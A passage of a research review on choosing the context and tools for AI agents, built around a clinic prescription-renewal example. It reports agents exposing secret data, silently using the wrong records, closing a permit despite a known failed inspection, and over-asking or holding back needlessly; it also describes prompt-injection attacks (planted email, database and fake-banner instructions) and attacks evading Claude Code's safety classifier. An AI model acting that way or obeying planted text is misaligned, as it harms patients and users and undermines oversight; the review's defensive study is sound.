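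These percentages refer to names, places, dates and similar details, not whole messages. The method also serves more to measure than to filter. Checking whether an answer to a chat message is still good enough requires the answer to the full message, so the model has already seen the whole message.

Predicting the minimum without a search is harder. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to choose what to hide, most choices disclosed more than the search had found necessary for GPT-5. The models tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them. Some choices hid so much that the answer got worse. A few hid more than the search had and still worked, so the search doesn't always find the true minimum. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to identify what information they need, which would be a problem for any design that lets an agent request its own context.

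### When the missing detail is about the user

An answer that is good for most people can be dangerous for the person who asked. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark that measures how much models depend on knowing a user's circumstances. Its 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic, cover seven areas, including health, money and relationships. Each pairs a question with a profile of up to ten facts, such as age, job, health, emotional state and any history of self-harm. In one, a 23-year-old with anxiety asks whether to leave a partner of five years.

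Six models answered each question twice, once with the profile and once without. GPT-4o then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on attention to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation. It always had the profile, even when the answering model didn't. Its grades correlated closely with those of human graders on 350 sample cases (r = 0.92).

The average score was 2.79 without the profile and 4.00 with it, and all six models improved. Wu and colleagues report average grades, so we can't tell from this result how often an answer was dangerous. The grading also favors answers written with a profile, because a model can hardly tailor its advice to facts it doesn't have. The gain therefore reflects both safety and ordinary helpfulness. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

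Some facts helped much more than others, and emotional state and mental health made the largest difference on their own. When Wu and colleagues allowed only three facts per user, always supplying the three that were best on average gave only moderate results. Choosing the best three for each user, by trying all 120 combinations, did better. A fixed permission scope has the same weakness, because it provides the same kinds of facts for every user even when others would help more.

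Asking users for the missing facts recovered much of the loss. Wu and colleagues had the models ask for one fact at a time and check after each answer whether they had enough to reply safely. This raised the average score from 2.86 to 3.56. Using similar earlier cases to plan the order of the questions raised it to 3.77, with an average of 2.7 questions per user. A system can therefore start with very little personal data and ask for more when the topic requires it, as long as the user is there to answer.

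This can be reconciled with the finding that GPT-5 can do without most personal details, because the studies removed different information and judged answers by different standards. A history of self-harm can change what advice is safe, but a name or a street rarely does. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the answer still fulfilled the request, while the PENGUIN grader checked whether it suited the user.

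An action can also be harmless for one user and unsafe for another, as with the clinic's two patients. *PSG-Agent* (2025) therefore proposes that safety checks for agents calculate the risk of each action from the user's profile and history.

A model that has the user's profile may still use it badly. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested models that had the profile and found that prompting them to reason step by step made them safer, but not safe enough for real use. Personal context can also mislead a model, as the old notes in the clinic's records did. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) introduces a benchmark for cases in which stored personal information makes a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, a note that the user is a nurse might make a question about fatal doses seem routine.

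### Adequate as well as limited

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, so it covers the risks of both too little data and too much. Engineers tend to concentrate on the limit. Li and Xu cite the article as a rule about minimization, as do Zhou and colleagues.

The word "adequate" means that withholding data isn't automatically the legally cautious choice. As with least privilege, how much data is enough depends on the purpose. A prescription list without the potassium result is arguably inadequate for deciding whether a renewal is safe, but it may be enough for preparing requests for a doctor who checks the results.

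A warning flag, or access to one test for one patient, could give the agent adequate information without showing it the whole chart, which would satisfy both halves of the rule.

### Removing a message after using it

Security filters often remove text because whoever wrote it may be trying to control the agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to organize an agent so that such text can't trigger harmful actions. In one, the context-minimization pattern, the system deletes the user's message once it is no longer needed. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, the model first turns the request into a database search. The system then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

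Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a medical chatbot. A model summarizes the patient's symptoms and looks for a matching answer in a database, or asks a doctor if it finds none. The system deletes the patient's original message, and the model explains the diagnosis to her using only the summary and the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation will not reflect anything in her message that the summary left out.

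Suppose a patient writes that she feels weak and has started using a salt substitute, but the summary mentions only the weakness. The doctor never learns about the potassium in the salt substitute, and the model that explains the diagnosis can't detect the omission because it no longer has the message. A stricter version also deletes the summary before the model writes its explanation, so the explanation can't address anything the patient said.

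They also suggest a summary with fixed fields and no free text, so that an attacker has nowhere to put instructions. The summary should keep most of its usefulness if a rigid form can describe the symptoms. A field for recent changes in diet would catch the salt substitute, but only if the designer thought to include one.

### A planner that never reads the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model altogether. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a complete program for the task. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes values from the second model into it. It also tracks where each value came from, so it can block a step such as sending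 private data to an outsider.

Text in an email can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that the planner didn't write. That stops a planted instruction to forward the inbox. It also stops legitimate instructions, as a task at the clinic shows. A doctor tells the agent to make the change requested in a letter from the hospital. The planner can't read the letter. It expects a new dose and writes this program:

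1. Open the newest hospital letter.
2. Have the second model find the drug and the new dose.
3. Change the prescription to that dose.

The letter actually asks the clinic to stop the patient's blood-pressure tablets at once and book a blood test for Thursday. The program should cancel the prescription and book the test, but it contains neither step. The second model can read the request but can only fill in a drug and a dose. If it reports that there is no new dose, the program stops. If it returns the old dose, the program saves the prescription unchanged and the patient keeps taking the tablets.

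An ordinary agent would read the letter and take both steps. It might also obey a forged letter that told it to cancel the prescriptions of ten other patients. CaMeL cannot let through only the genuine letter, so it prevents the planner from following either one.

The planner could write more branches, such as one for stopping a drug and another for booking a test, and a final branch that sends any other letter to the doctor. That final branch would be safe, but it would give the doctor back work he had just delegated. Isolation also doesn't prevent a letter from supplying false values. If a forged letter gave the wrong dose for the right drug, the original program would enter it unless a separate rule checked doses.

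### What isolation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, and found that it lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was smaller but still substantial, at 13.4 points. They probably lost less because stronger models write plans that cover more possibilities.

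Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Some failures were silent. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period, and the program continued with that data. At the clinic, the equivalent would be asking for last week's potassium result, receiving last year's, and using it to renew the prescription.

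The benefit also varied by model. On a second benchmark, with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 1.5% to zero for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these results don't show immunity, since attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model in other tests. But a designer who uses a strong model for low-risk work may decide that the protection isn't worth the tasks the agent can no longer complete.

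CaMeL also needs changes when agents delegate to one another. In one test, an agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and a second agent sent a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database reached the second agent inside the coordinating agent's request, so the second agent treated it as trusted and emailed the details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. After that, no attack succeeded. Task success on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average, though by less than one point for the two strongest models.

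### Letting a little information back in

Two newer designs let the planner respond to events without reading untrusted text. The first plans for more events in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click through ordinary programs and websites. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program that sends a second model yes-or-no questions as it runs, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and includes a response to each answer. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on an earlier benchmark of simpler tasks, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

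This works because screens are fairly predictable. Even so, the leading models kept at most 57% of their normal performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Foerster and colleagues state that such designs remain fundamentally limited when the untrusted data specifies the steps, as the hospital letter does. An attacker can also exploit the prepared branches. In one of the researchers' attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner, and the agent clicks it because its plan includes closing such banners.

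*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, November 2026) instead lets the planner revise its plan after a failure. The agent that failed picks a reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives only that reason and a set of permitted repairs. A malicious agent can therefore choose a misleading reason but can't write instructions to the planner. Software then checks the revised plan against the user's permissions.

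Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on their own set of tasks that require a change of plan, against ControlValve, an earlier defense that settles the permitted steps in advance:

| | Kaer | ControlValve |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.3% | 69.8% |
| Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.0% | 80.4% |

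Kaer did better on both measures with both models, so some of the earlier loss came from the rigid plan and wasn't necessary for security. But Kaer revises a plan only after a failure, so an agent that returns last year's result and reports success wouldn't trigger a revision. Mallick and colleagues added an optional check in which a language model inspects each agent's output, and the rate of successful defense rose from about 87% to 96.8% with both models. They designed the check to catch malicious agents, but it might also catch an honest mistake about dates.

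The hospital letter would still be difficult. The planner could send it to a doctor if the list of reasons included "the letter asks for a step outside the plan", but it could book the blood test itself only if the list also had an entry for that.

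## Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent that lacks a decisive fact can still act safely if it realizes the fact is missing, because it can then look the fact up, ask someone or refer the patient. But it needs some cue to notice that the fact is missing.

### Marked and silent omissions

An error message or other marker alerts an agent that something is missing, but a silent omission does not. For example, an agent given only a clinic's prescription list can't tell from it whether blood test results were left out or the clinic never tested anyone's blood.

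Silent omissions are hard to detect because they can leave a model with the same context whether a patient's renewal is safe or dangerous. The model is then equally likely to raise a question in either case. Suppose 1,000 renewal requests look alike and 20 are dangerous. An agent that asks about 90% of the dangerous requests must also ask about 90% of the safe ones, so it catches 18 dangerous renewals and asks 882 unnecessary questions. A better model can't improve that ratio unless the requests differ in some way it can see.

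A better model can, however, infer more from the differences that do appear in its context, such as the name of the drug. It can infer that renewals of this kind often depend on a blood test, but not whether this patient's result is dangerous.

A marker supplies some of that knowledge, and the designer can choose how much. If every record carries a note that laboratory results exist but are hidden, the note reveals nothing about any one patient. If the note appears only after a recent test, it reveals that somebody ordered one. If it appears only when the result is abnormal, it reveals as much as the warning flag described earlier.

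### Missing context and unused context

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes insufficient context, when the model's input lacks essential information, from a context miss, when the agent overlooks relevant information that it already has.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a context miss by an agent that handles building permits. A summary says that one building has passed all its inspections, but the agent checks the source records and finds that the fire-safety inspection is still waiting to be redone. A simulated user presses it not to turn this into a full review. Although the agent has already found the decisive fact, it then reports that it found no blocking discrepancy and closes the permit.

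Bi and colleagues built AgentScope, a tool that uses a language model to search an agent's log for such failures. Its working definitions are narrower than the general ones. It records insufficient context only if the agent says that information is missing and it really is absent. It records a context miss if the agent says something is missing when it was there, or reaches a firm conclusion without citing evidence, but the formal check again starts from steps where the agent said something was missing. The clinic's agent never says this, so both checks would probably fail to detect its dangerous renewal. A company that used this method to count silent omissions could find almost none even if it had many.

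Failures are hard to diagnose from logs. On logs where Bi and colleagues had planted a failure, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 identified the right type of failure in about 45% of cases and the exact step in about 30%. When GPT-5.1 read the whole log at once, it identified the type in 18 to 19% of cases and the step in 2 to 4%.

### Acting before looking

Often the agent could have looked the fact up and didn't. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, studied failed runs by GPT-5-mini on two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, such as email and shopping, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. They took 30 failures from each and sorted them by cause:

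| Cause of the failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without getting the information it needed | 8 | 11 |
| The agent had the information and overlooked it | 20 | 10 |
| Something else | 2 | 9 |

With only 30 runs, the true share for the first row could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 44% on ALFWorld and from 22 to 54% on AppWorld. These are shares of failures, not of all runs. A simple script labeled the ALFWorld runs, putting a run in the first row if the agent never found the object it needed or found only one of two. That may reflect poor searching rather than a failure to notice a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the AppWorld runs after reading each log, and those labels fit the question better.

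Jiang and colleagues describe two patterns behind the first row. In one, the agent finds the right note or record but assumes what it contains and acts without opening it. In the other, the agent doesn't look beyond the tools it already knows. For example, one agent was asked to delete a payment card from every app, but it deleted the card from one app and assumed that no other app stored a card.

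Their remedy, ACCORD, checks any action that would change something, such as placing an order, before it runs. A second model, the checker, receives the proposed action, the task and the log so far. It picks out relevant facts from the log, looks up missing ones with read-only calls, and approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the main agent gets evidence or directions about what to look up, but not the checker's assessment, and proposes a new action. In one example, a user wants to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three unrelated items. The checker opens the cart before the order goes through. ACCORD also adds instructions to the main agent's prompt to survey the apps first and to read content instead of guessing it.

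The table gives the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5-mini completed:

| Version of the agent | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Rethinks each action without looking anything up | 60.1% | 40.1% |
| Told to survey the apps first | 61.9% | Not reported |
| Told to read content instead of guessing | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both instructions and the checker | 78.0% | 62.6% |

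The agent did slightly worse when it reconsidered its actions without looking anything up. Jiang and colleagues found that it often rejected good actions because of wrong assumptions about the apps. On the harder tasks, the two instructions, which add only a few sentences to the prompt, account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained. With the full method, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 73.4% to 84.2% on the same tasks. The checks require extra model calls before each change.

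### How often agents ask or hold back

When the agent can't find the fact itself, it has to ask or decline. Early tests of this used models that are now old and plain questions with no tools. *Sufficient Context* (2024) separates whether the documents given to a model are enough to infer the answer from whether the model then answers correctly, abstains or makes something up. A single accuracy score combines the two. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason at length lowered abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but often don't indicate when it can't.

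Noticing that something is missing is harder for agents because they may discover it only halfway through a task, and they can do damage before then. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act on one task and decline or ask on the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or a missing tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of skill at abstaining.

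Some agents stopped too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they canceled first, then found no suitable seat and reported the problem. At the clinic, the same mistake would be to issue the renewal and add a note recommending a blood test.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, varied what the instructions left out. They ran 48 tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses. With full instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of runs, nearly all within the rules. These are the results when a whole category of information was missing:

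| Missing from the instructions | Agent asked a question | Task completed | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Inputs and other context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Limits on what the agent may do | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked most often when they couldn't proceed without an answer. A missing limit didn't stop them from working, so they rarely asked about it and finished as often as before. The zero needs careful interpretation because the test held agents to rules that nobody had told them, though some of the rules were guessable. In one set of 141 runs with full instructions, the scoring software recorded exposure of secret or internal data once. Without the limits, it recorded this in 134 runs. The researchers had deliberately given the agents tools that reach such data, so the figure shows what agents do when they have this access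 but not how often they have it.

The harness also made a large difference. When information was missing or ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3% of its runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw. Nobody answered the questions during the test, but Huang and colleagues used the same agents' results with full instructions to estimate how much answers would have helped. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing, because so few agents had asked.

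Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found much the same in software operations. An instruction might tell an agent to delete "the old one" when several objects fit that description. Across five combinations of model and harness, agents touched the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs. (The paper gives this range in one place as a share of all runs and in another as a share of only the runs where the agent acted.) Agents were only slightly less willing to act when the same job was moved from a contained test system to a shared live one.

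### Needless questions

A model that asks about everything would do well on most of these tests, so a fair test must also count the times when it should have gone ahead. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action. The model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students judged the same scenarios, and the table compares five of the models with the majority view:

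| Model | Acted when most of the students would not | Held back when most of the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

All ten models made both mistakes. The students are a weak standard because they agreed only moderately with one another. Matching them also doesn't prove that a model understands the situation. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule, to ask whenever certain risky words appear, and it matched the students more often than eight of the models did.

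A second result matters more for real agents. When Pochampally had the models carry out 48 of the scenarios with tools instead of judging a proposed action, every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most cautious model in the table, asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the runs where it had to act. The cause is unclear because several things changed between the two settings, including whether the model saw a proposed action. Still, a model's answer about whether it would check the blood test doesn't reliably predict whether it will.

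Older and smaller models show the same tendency. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that all 19 open-weight models tested typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. In one task, similar to the clinic's, a user asks the agent to give a patient a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much. The agent should consult the patient's records. Extra safety training made four of the models much more careful but proportionally less helpful. None of the four learned to gather information and then offer the user clear options, although the training data contained examples of this behavior, which usually scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

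### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule says when an agent should ask. Let p be the chance that the answer changes the agent's action, H the harm that the change avoids, and c the cost of the question. An agent that doesn't ask loses pH on average. An agent that asks pays c every time, whatever the answer. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

p × H > c, or equivalently p > c / H.

This is the value of information again, set against a price.

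In the clinic example, 5 in 1,000 requests are dangerous. Renewing a dangerous request is a loss of 100 units, and a referral is a loss of 1. Suppose the agent can also ask a nurse for the patient's latest potassium, at a loss of 0.2. If the level is dangerous, the agent refers the patient and avoids a net loss of 99. The question is worth asking if p, the share of requests that are dangerous, is above 0.2 / 99, or about 2 in 1,000, and here it is 5 in 1,000. Over 1,000 requests, asking every time loses 200 units on questions and 5 on referrals, for a total of 205, compared with 500 for renewing everything.

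General knowledge greatly improves this. If 100 of the requests are for tablets that raise potassium, and those requests include all five dangerous cases, p is 5% for that group and zero for the rest. Asking about only those 100 brings the total to 20 + 5 = 25.

How well the rule works depends on how accurately the agent estimates p, and an agent that assumes the blood test was normal will put p near zero. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a similar result for a weaker model that decides when to hand a task to a stronger one, where the method's performance depends on how accurately the weaker model estimates its own success.

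The person who gets the question must also know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, finds that a question is useful only if it concerns something that affects the result and a typical user can answer it. If q is the chance of a correct answer, the test becomes p × q × H > c. The clinic's agent could ask the patient for her potassium result. If one patient in 50 knows it, the question is worth 0.05 × 0.02 × 99, or about 0.1 units, even for the risky tablets. That is less than c if the patient's time is worth as much as the nurse's.

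Models should ask more often as the possible harm grows, but they don't do so consistently. Ji and colleagues saw little sign that models do this at all. In Pochampally's scenarios, higher stakes lowered the rate of acting by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Questions that people stop reading

An agent following this rule might ask so often that nobody would read its questions. People approve most of what agents show them, and the rule as written ignores this because it treats every question as an equal burden, however many the agent asks.

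Suppose the nurse checks the chart properly when she gets 100 questions, but with 1,000 she answers half of them "fine" without looking. Asking about everything then catches only half of the five dangerous cases on average. The total cost is 200 for the questions, 2.5 for referrals and 250 for harm from the missed cases, or 452.5, which is hardly better than never asking. The 900 extra questions found nothing and made the other 100 half as useful. So c should include how much each question reduces the attention given to the others, which makes the cost of questions with a low p much higher than it appears.

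The objection is therefore a reason for agents to ask selectively rather than stay silent. It is hard to get them to do this through instructions alone. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to clarify either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They propose training models instead, with a reward for each question equal to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A separate reward depends on whether the original query was ambiguous.

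An agent can also avoid some questions by searching first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person with limited attention who answers questions from agents working on several tasks. In this model, an agent that has finished everything else it can do should compare its number of failed searches with two thresholds to decide whether to search again or ask. An agent with other work left has a reason to ask sooner, since it loses less time waiting, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In practice, agents often ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of 100 office-task sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash in none of 100. The two that asked did so, on average, about halfway through their work, when an agent may already have acted on a guess.

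The form of the question matters too. When Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a plain "yes, go ahead", the reply settled 117 of 120 simple requests for permission but only a third of the questions about timing. At the clinic, the simple request is riskier because a tired nurse can answer "May I renew this?" without opening the chart. She would have to check the chart to answer "What was her last potassium result, and when?"

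### When the agent may not look

Searching first doesn't help the clinic's agent, because its scope excludes the laboratory results. Under the same scope, a checker like ACCORD's would recognize that the renewal depends on a blood test but fail to look up the result. Jiang and colleagues instruct the AppWorld checker to approve an action if its lookups are inconclusive. That default is sensible for a shopping order, where needless rejections would stall the work, but the checker should refer the request by default when the drug can stop the heart.

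The designer could give the checker more access than the agent, so that the checker reads the potassium result and returns only an approval or a rejection. The result would then never enter the agent's context. But the checker also reads the agent's log, which contains patients' messages, so an instruction planted in a message could still reach the checker. Asking the nurse discloses about as little and gives no model access to the results.

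The clinic can also use a written rule instead of relying on the agent to notice that something is missing. Pochampally tested three models on cases where a written rule determined whether to act or ask, and they chose correctly 97 to 100% of the time. One sentence in the standing instructions could list the tablets that raise potassium and tell the agent to ask a nurse before renewing any of them. That sentence would mark the omission, so the agent would need no medical insight to respond to it, but it would not cover tablets missing from the list.

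## How to choose the context and tools an agent needs

The clinic can tell its agent to ask a nurse about certain tablets, but someone has to list those tablets and decide what else the agent sees and which tools it gets. Much published advice tells designers to supply as little as possible. Designers also have to give any agent that must judge the effects of its actions enough information to do so.

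### Little context or enough context

Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends giving an agent the smallest set of "high-signal tokens" that makes the desired outcome likely. It suggests starting with a minimal prompt and the best available model, then adding instructions when tests reveal failures. It also warns against large tool sets, because a model can't be expected to choose the right tool if a human engineer can't say which one fits the situation. Material the agent may need later can stay outside the context, which then holds only a file path or link to that material.

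Microsoft gave similar advice about permissions in July 2026. It recommends creating a separate role for each small task, such as drafting a ticket. It also recommends separating read access from write access and requiring extra approval for deletions and exports. An agent that needs more access for one job should get it only for a limited time. Otherwise, permissions tend to grow. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad role for reading, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it wide write access instead of redesigning the role.

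Neither company tells designers to leave out what the job requires, but it is hard to know what that includes. Anthropic notes that a minimal context isn't necessarily short, and that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

A context is complete if it contains everything the current decision depends on, and concise if it contains little else. The model has to guess at whatever is missing, and unneeded material can distract it. These two goals conflict even when the context window is large, because adding a record that might matter makes the context less concise, and summarizing that record removes details the decision may depend on. Both goals also require judging what is relevant, which no designer can do perfectly in advance.

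One compromise is to keep a short index of the available records in the context and let the agent open them when it needs to. This works only if the agent opens the relevant records. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents that got no reminder opened a project's policy on AI contributions in 12 of 347 runs, not counting the instruction file that loads automatically.

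Experience with one safety component shows that leaving out context can both help and hurt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model, the classifier, judges risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the tool results, which could contain planted instructions, or the agent's own explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic gave it this extra text, it did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages as well, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

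After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic added back a few facts the classifier had lacked, such as whether a code repository was public and what unsaved work a command might destroy. It also added rules for handling data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of these attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

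Whether a repository is public can determine whether sending code to it is routine or a leak. The classifier improved when Anthropic withheld long, persuasive text, and again when Anthropic supplied short facts that the decision depended on, though the new rules may account for part of the second improvement.

### What instruction files add

Many software projects include a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. Researchers have used these files to test whether extra context helps.

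Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an AGENTS.md file, and on 300 tasks from popular projects without one. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files the agents generated for themselves lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%.

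The agents followed the instructions. They used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But many files also contained an overview of the code, and agents with these files did not find the relevant code any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that are not already in the project's other documentation.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three ways of supplying instructions, using 17 tasks from three projects. These are the shares of runs that passed the tests:

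| Instructions supplied | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages the agent can open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri examined runs that had narrowly failed and found that the agents had lacked skill more than facts. In one run, the agent learned the relevant rule from the code but programmed the check incorrectly. However, the study was small, and Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

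A warning in a project's file that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes did seem to change behavior. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the pages. This result comes from only a few tasks, and Codex showed no similar time saving. The evidence on time and token use is also mixed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites a study in which agents with an AGENTS.md file took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens.

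These studies provide little evidence about safety, because they score an agent on whether its code passes the tests. A rule such as "leave the billing system alone" may prevent rare but serious damage without improving that score. Khatri also leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact the agent couldn't infer, such as a patient's potassium result.

Instructions can also go out of date. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90% of choices in one experiment without the researchers' one-sentence fix. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains why this happens. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" describes the code at the time the line was written, but it reads as a command. Claude Code then presents the whole file to the model as instructions it must follow exactly.

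The clinic could make the same mistake by writing "potassium results reach the chart within a day" in its standing instructions. If the laboratory slows down, the agent will keep relying on that sentence. Each line of the instructions therefore needs someone to check it from time to time.

### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure is a synthesis of the evidence so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

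1. List the actions that could do serious or irreversible harm.
2. For each action, list the facts that would change whether it is acceptable.
3. Choose the narrowest carrier for each fact. This could be the full record, a flag derived from it, a check inside the tool, or a person.
4. Keep an action available that is safe when a fact is missing.
5. Store standing rules where a summary can't drop them.
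6. Tell the agent what it can't see and how to request it.

Starting with the agent's actions makes the list of facts much shorter. For a prescription renewal, the designer only has to ask a doctor and a pharmacist what would make the renewal wrong, rather than consider which of the thousands of facts about the patient might matter. The doctor and pharmacist will still forget things, so the list can't guarantee that the agent sees everything it needs.

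The clinic's agent can renew a prescription, refuse it, refer it to a doctor and write to the patient. Nobody can undo a renewal once the patient has swallowed the tablets. A refusal interrupts treatment, a referral can come too late, and a message can disclose private facts to the wrong person. For the blood-pressure tablets, the clinic's list might look like this:

| Fact | What it changes | Carrier |
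|---|---|---|
| Her potassium is high | Whether to renew | A flag that reads "high", "normal" or "no recent test" |
| The hospital has stopped the tablets | Whether to renew | A staff member who reads hospital letters and marks the prescription |
| The prescription belongs to someone else with the same name | Whether to renew | A check in the renewal tool that compares dates of birth |
| She has started a salt substitute | Whether to renew | Her own message, which the agent reads in full |
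| She has only two tablets left | How urgent a referral is | A question to her |

The potassium flag needs its third value because, with only "high" and "normal", a patient who had never had a test would probably show up as normal. Someone also has to decide how recent a test must be and update the limits if medical advice changes.

Hospital letters are harder to reduce to a flag because they can contain anything, and a forged one can contain instructions, so a person reads them. The tool can check the date of birth itself because the rule is exact and the agent doesn't need the details.

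As the fallback, the clinic adds an urgent referral that goes to whichever doctor is on duty. A limit on the number of ordinary referrals shouldn't apply to it, or the agent could lose its only safe action on the busiest day.

The fifth step is mainly a job for the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions for harnesses, each with a testable requirement. After every summary, the harness should reload the standing rules from their source and restore the user's typed messages word for word, up to a size limit. This fits the earlier finding that restored rules prevent violations. Joshi also points out that when a person makes a decision by clicking an option, the harness may store it as a tool result, which the next summary can drop. A doctor's rule to "refer all potassium cases" could be lost this way if the doctor clicked it instead of typing it.

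For the sixth step, the clinic can use the earlier note about hidden laboratory results and add that a nurse can answer questions about them. Such statements must be true, but Joshi's harness included instructions to use two tools that weren't on the model's tool list, although the model may have been able to load them. When an action is refused, the message should state that it didn't happen and name the person or rule responsible for the refusal. Joshi's requirements come mostly from building and testing that one harness, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

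### When a check can replace knowledge

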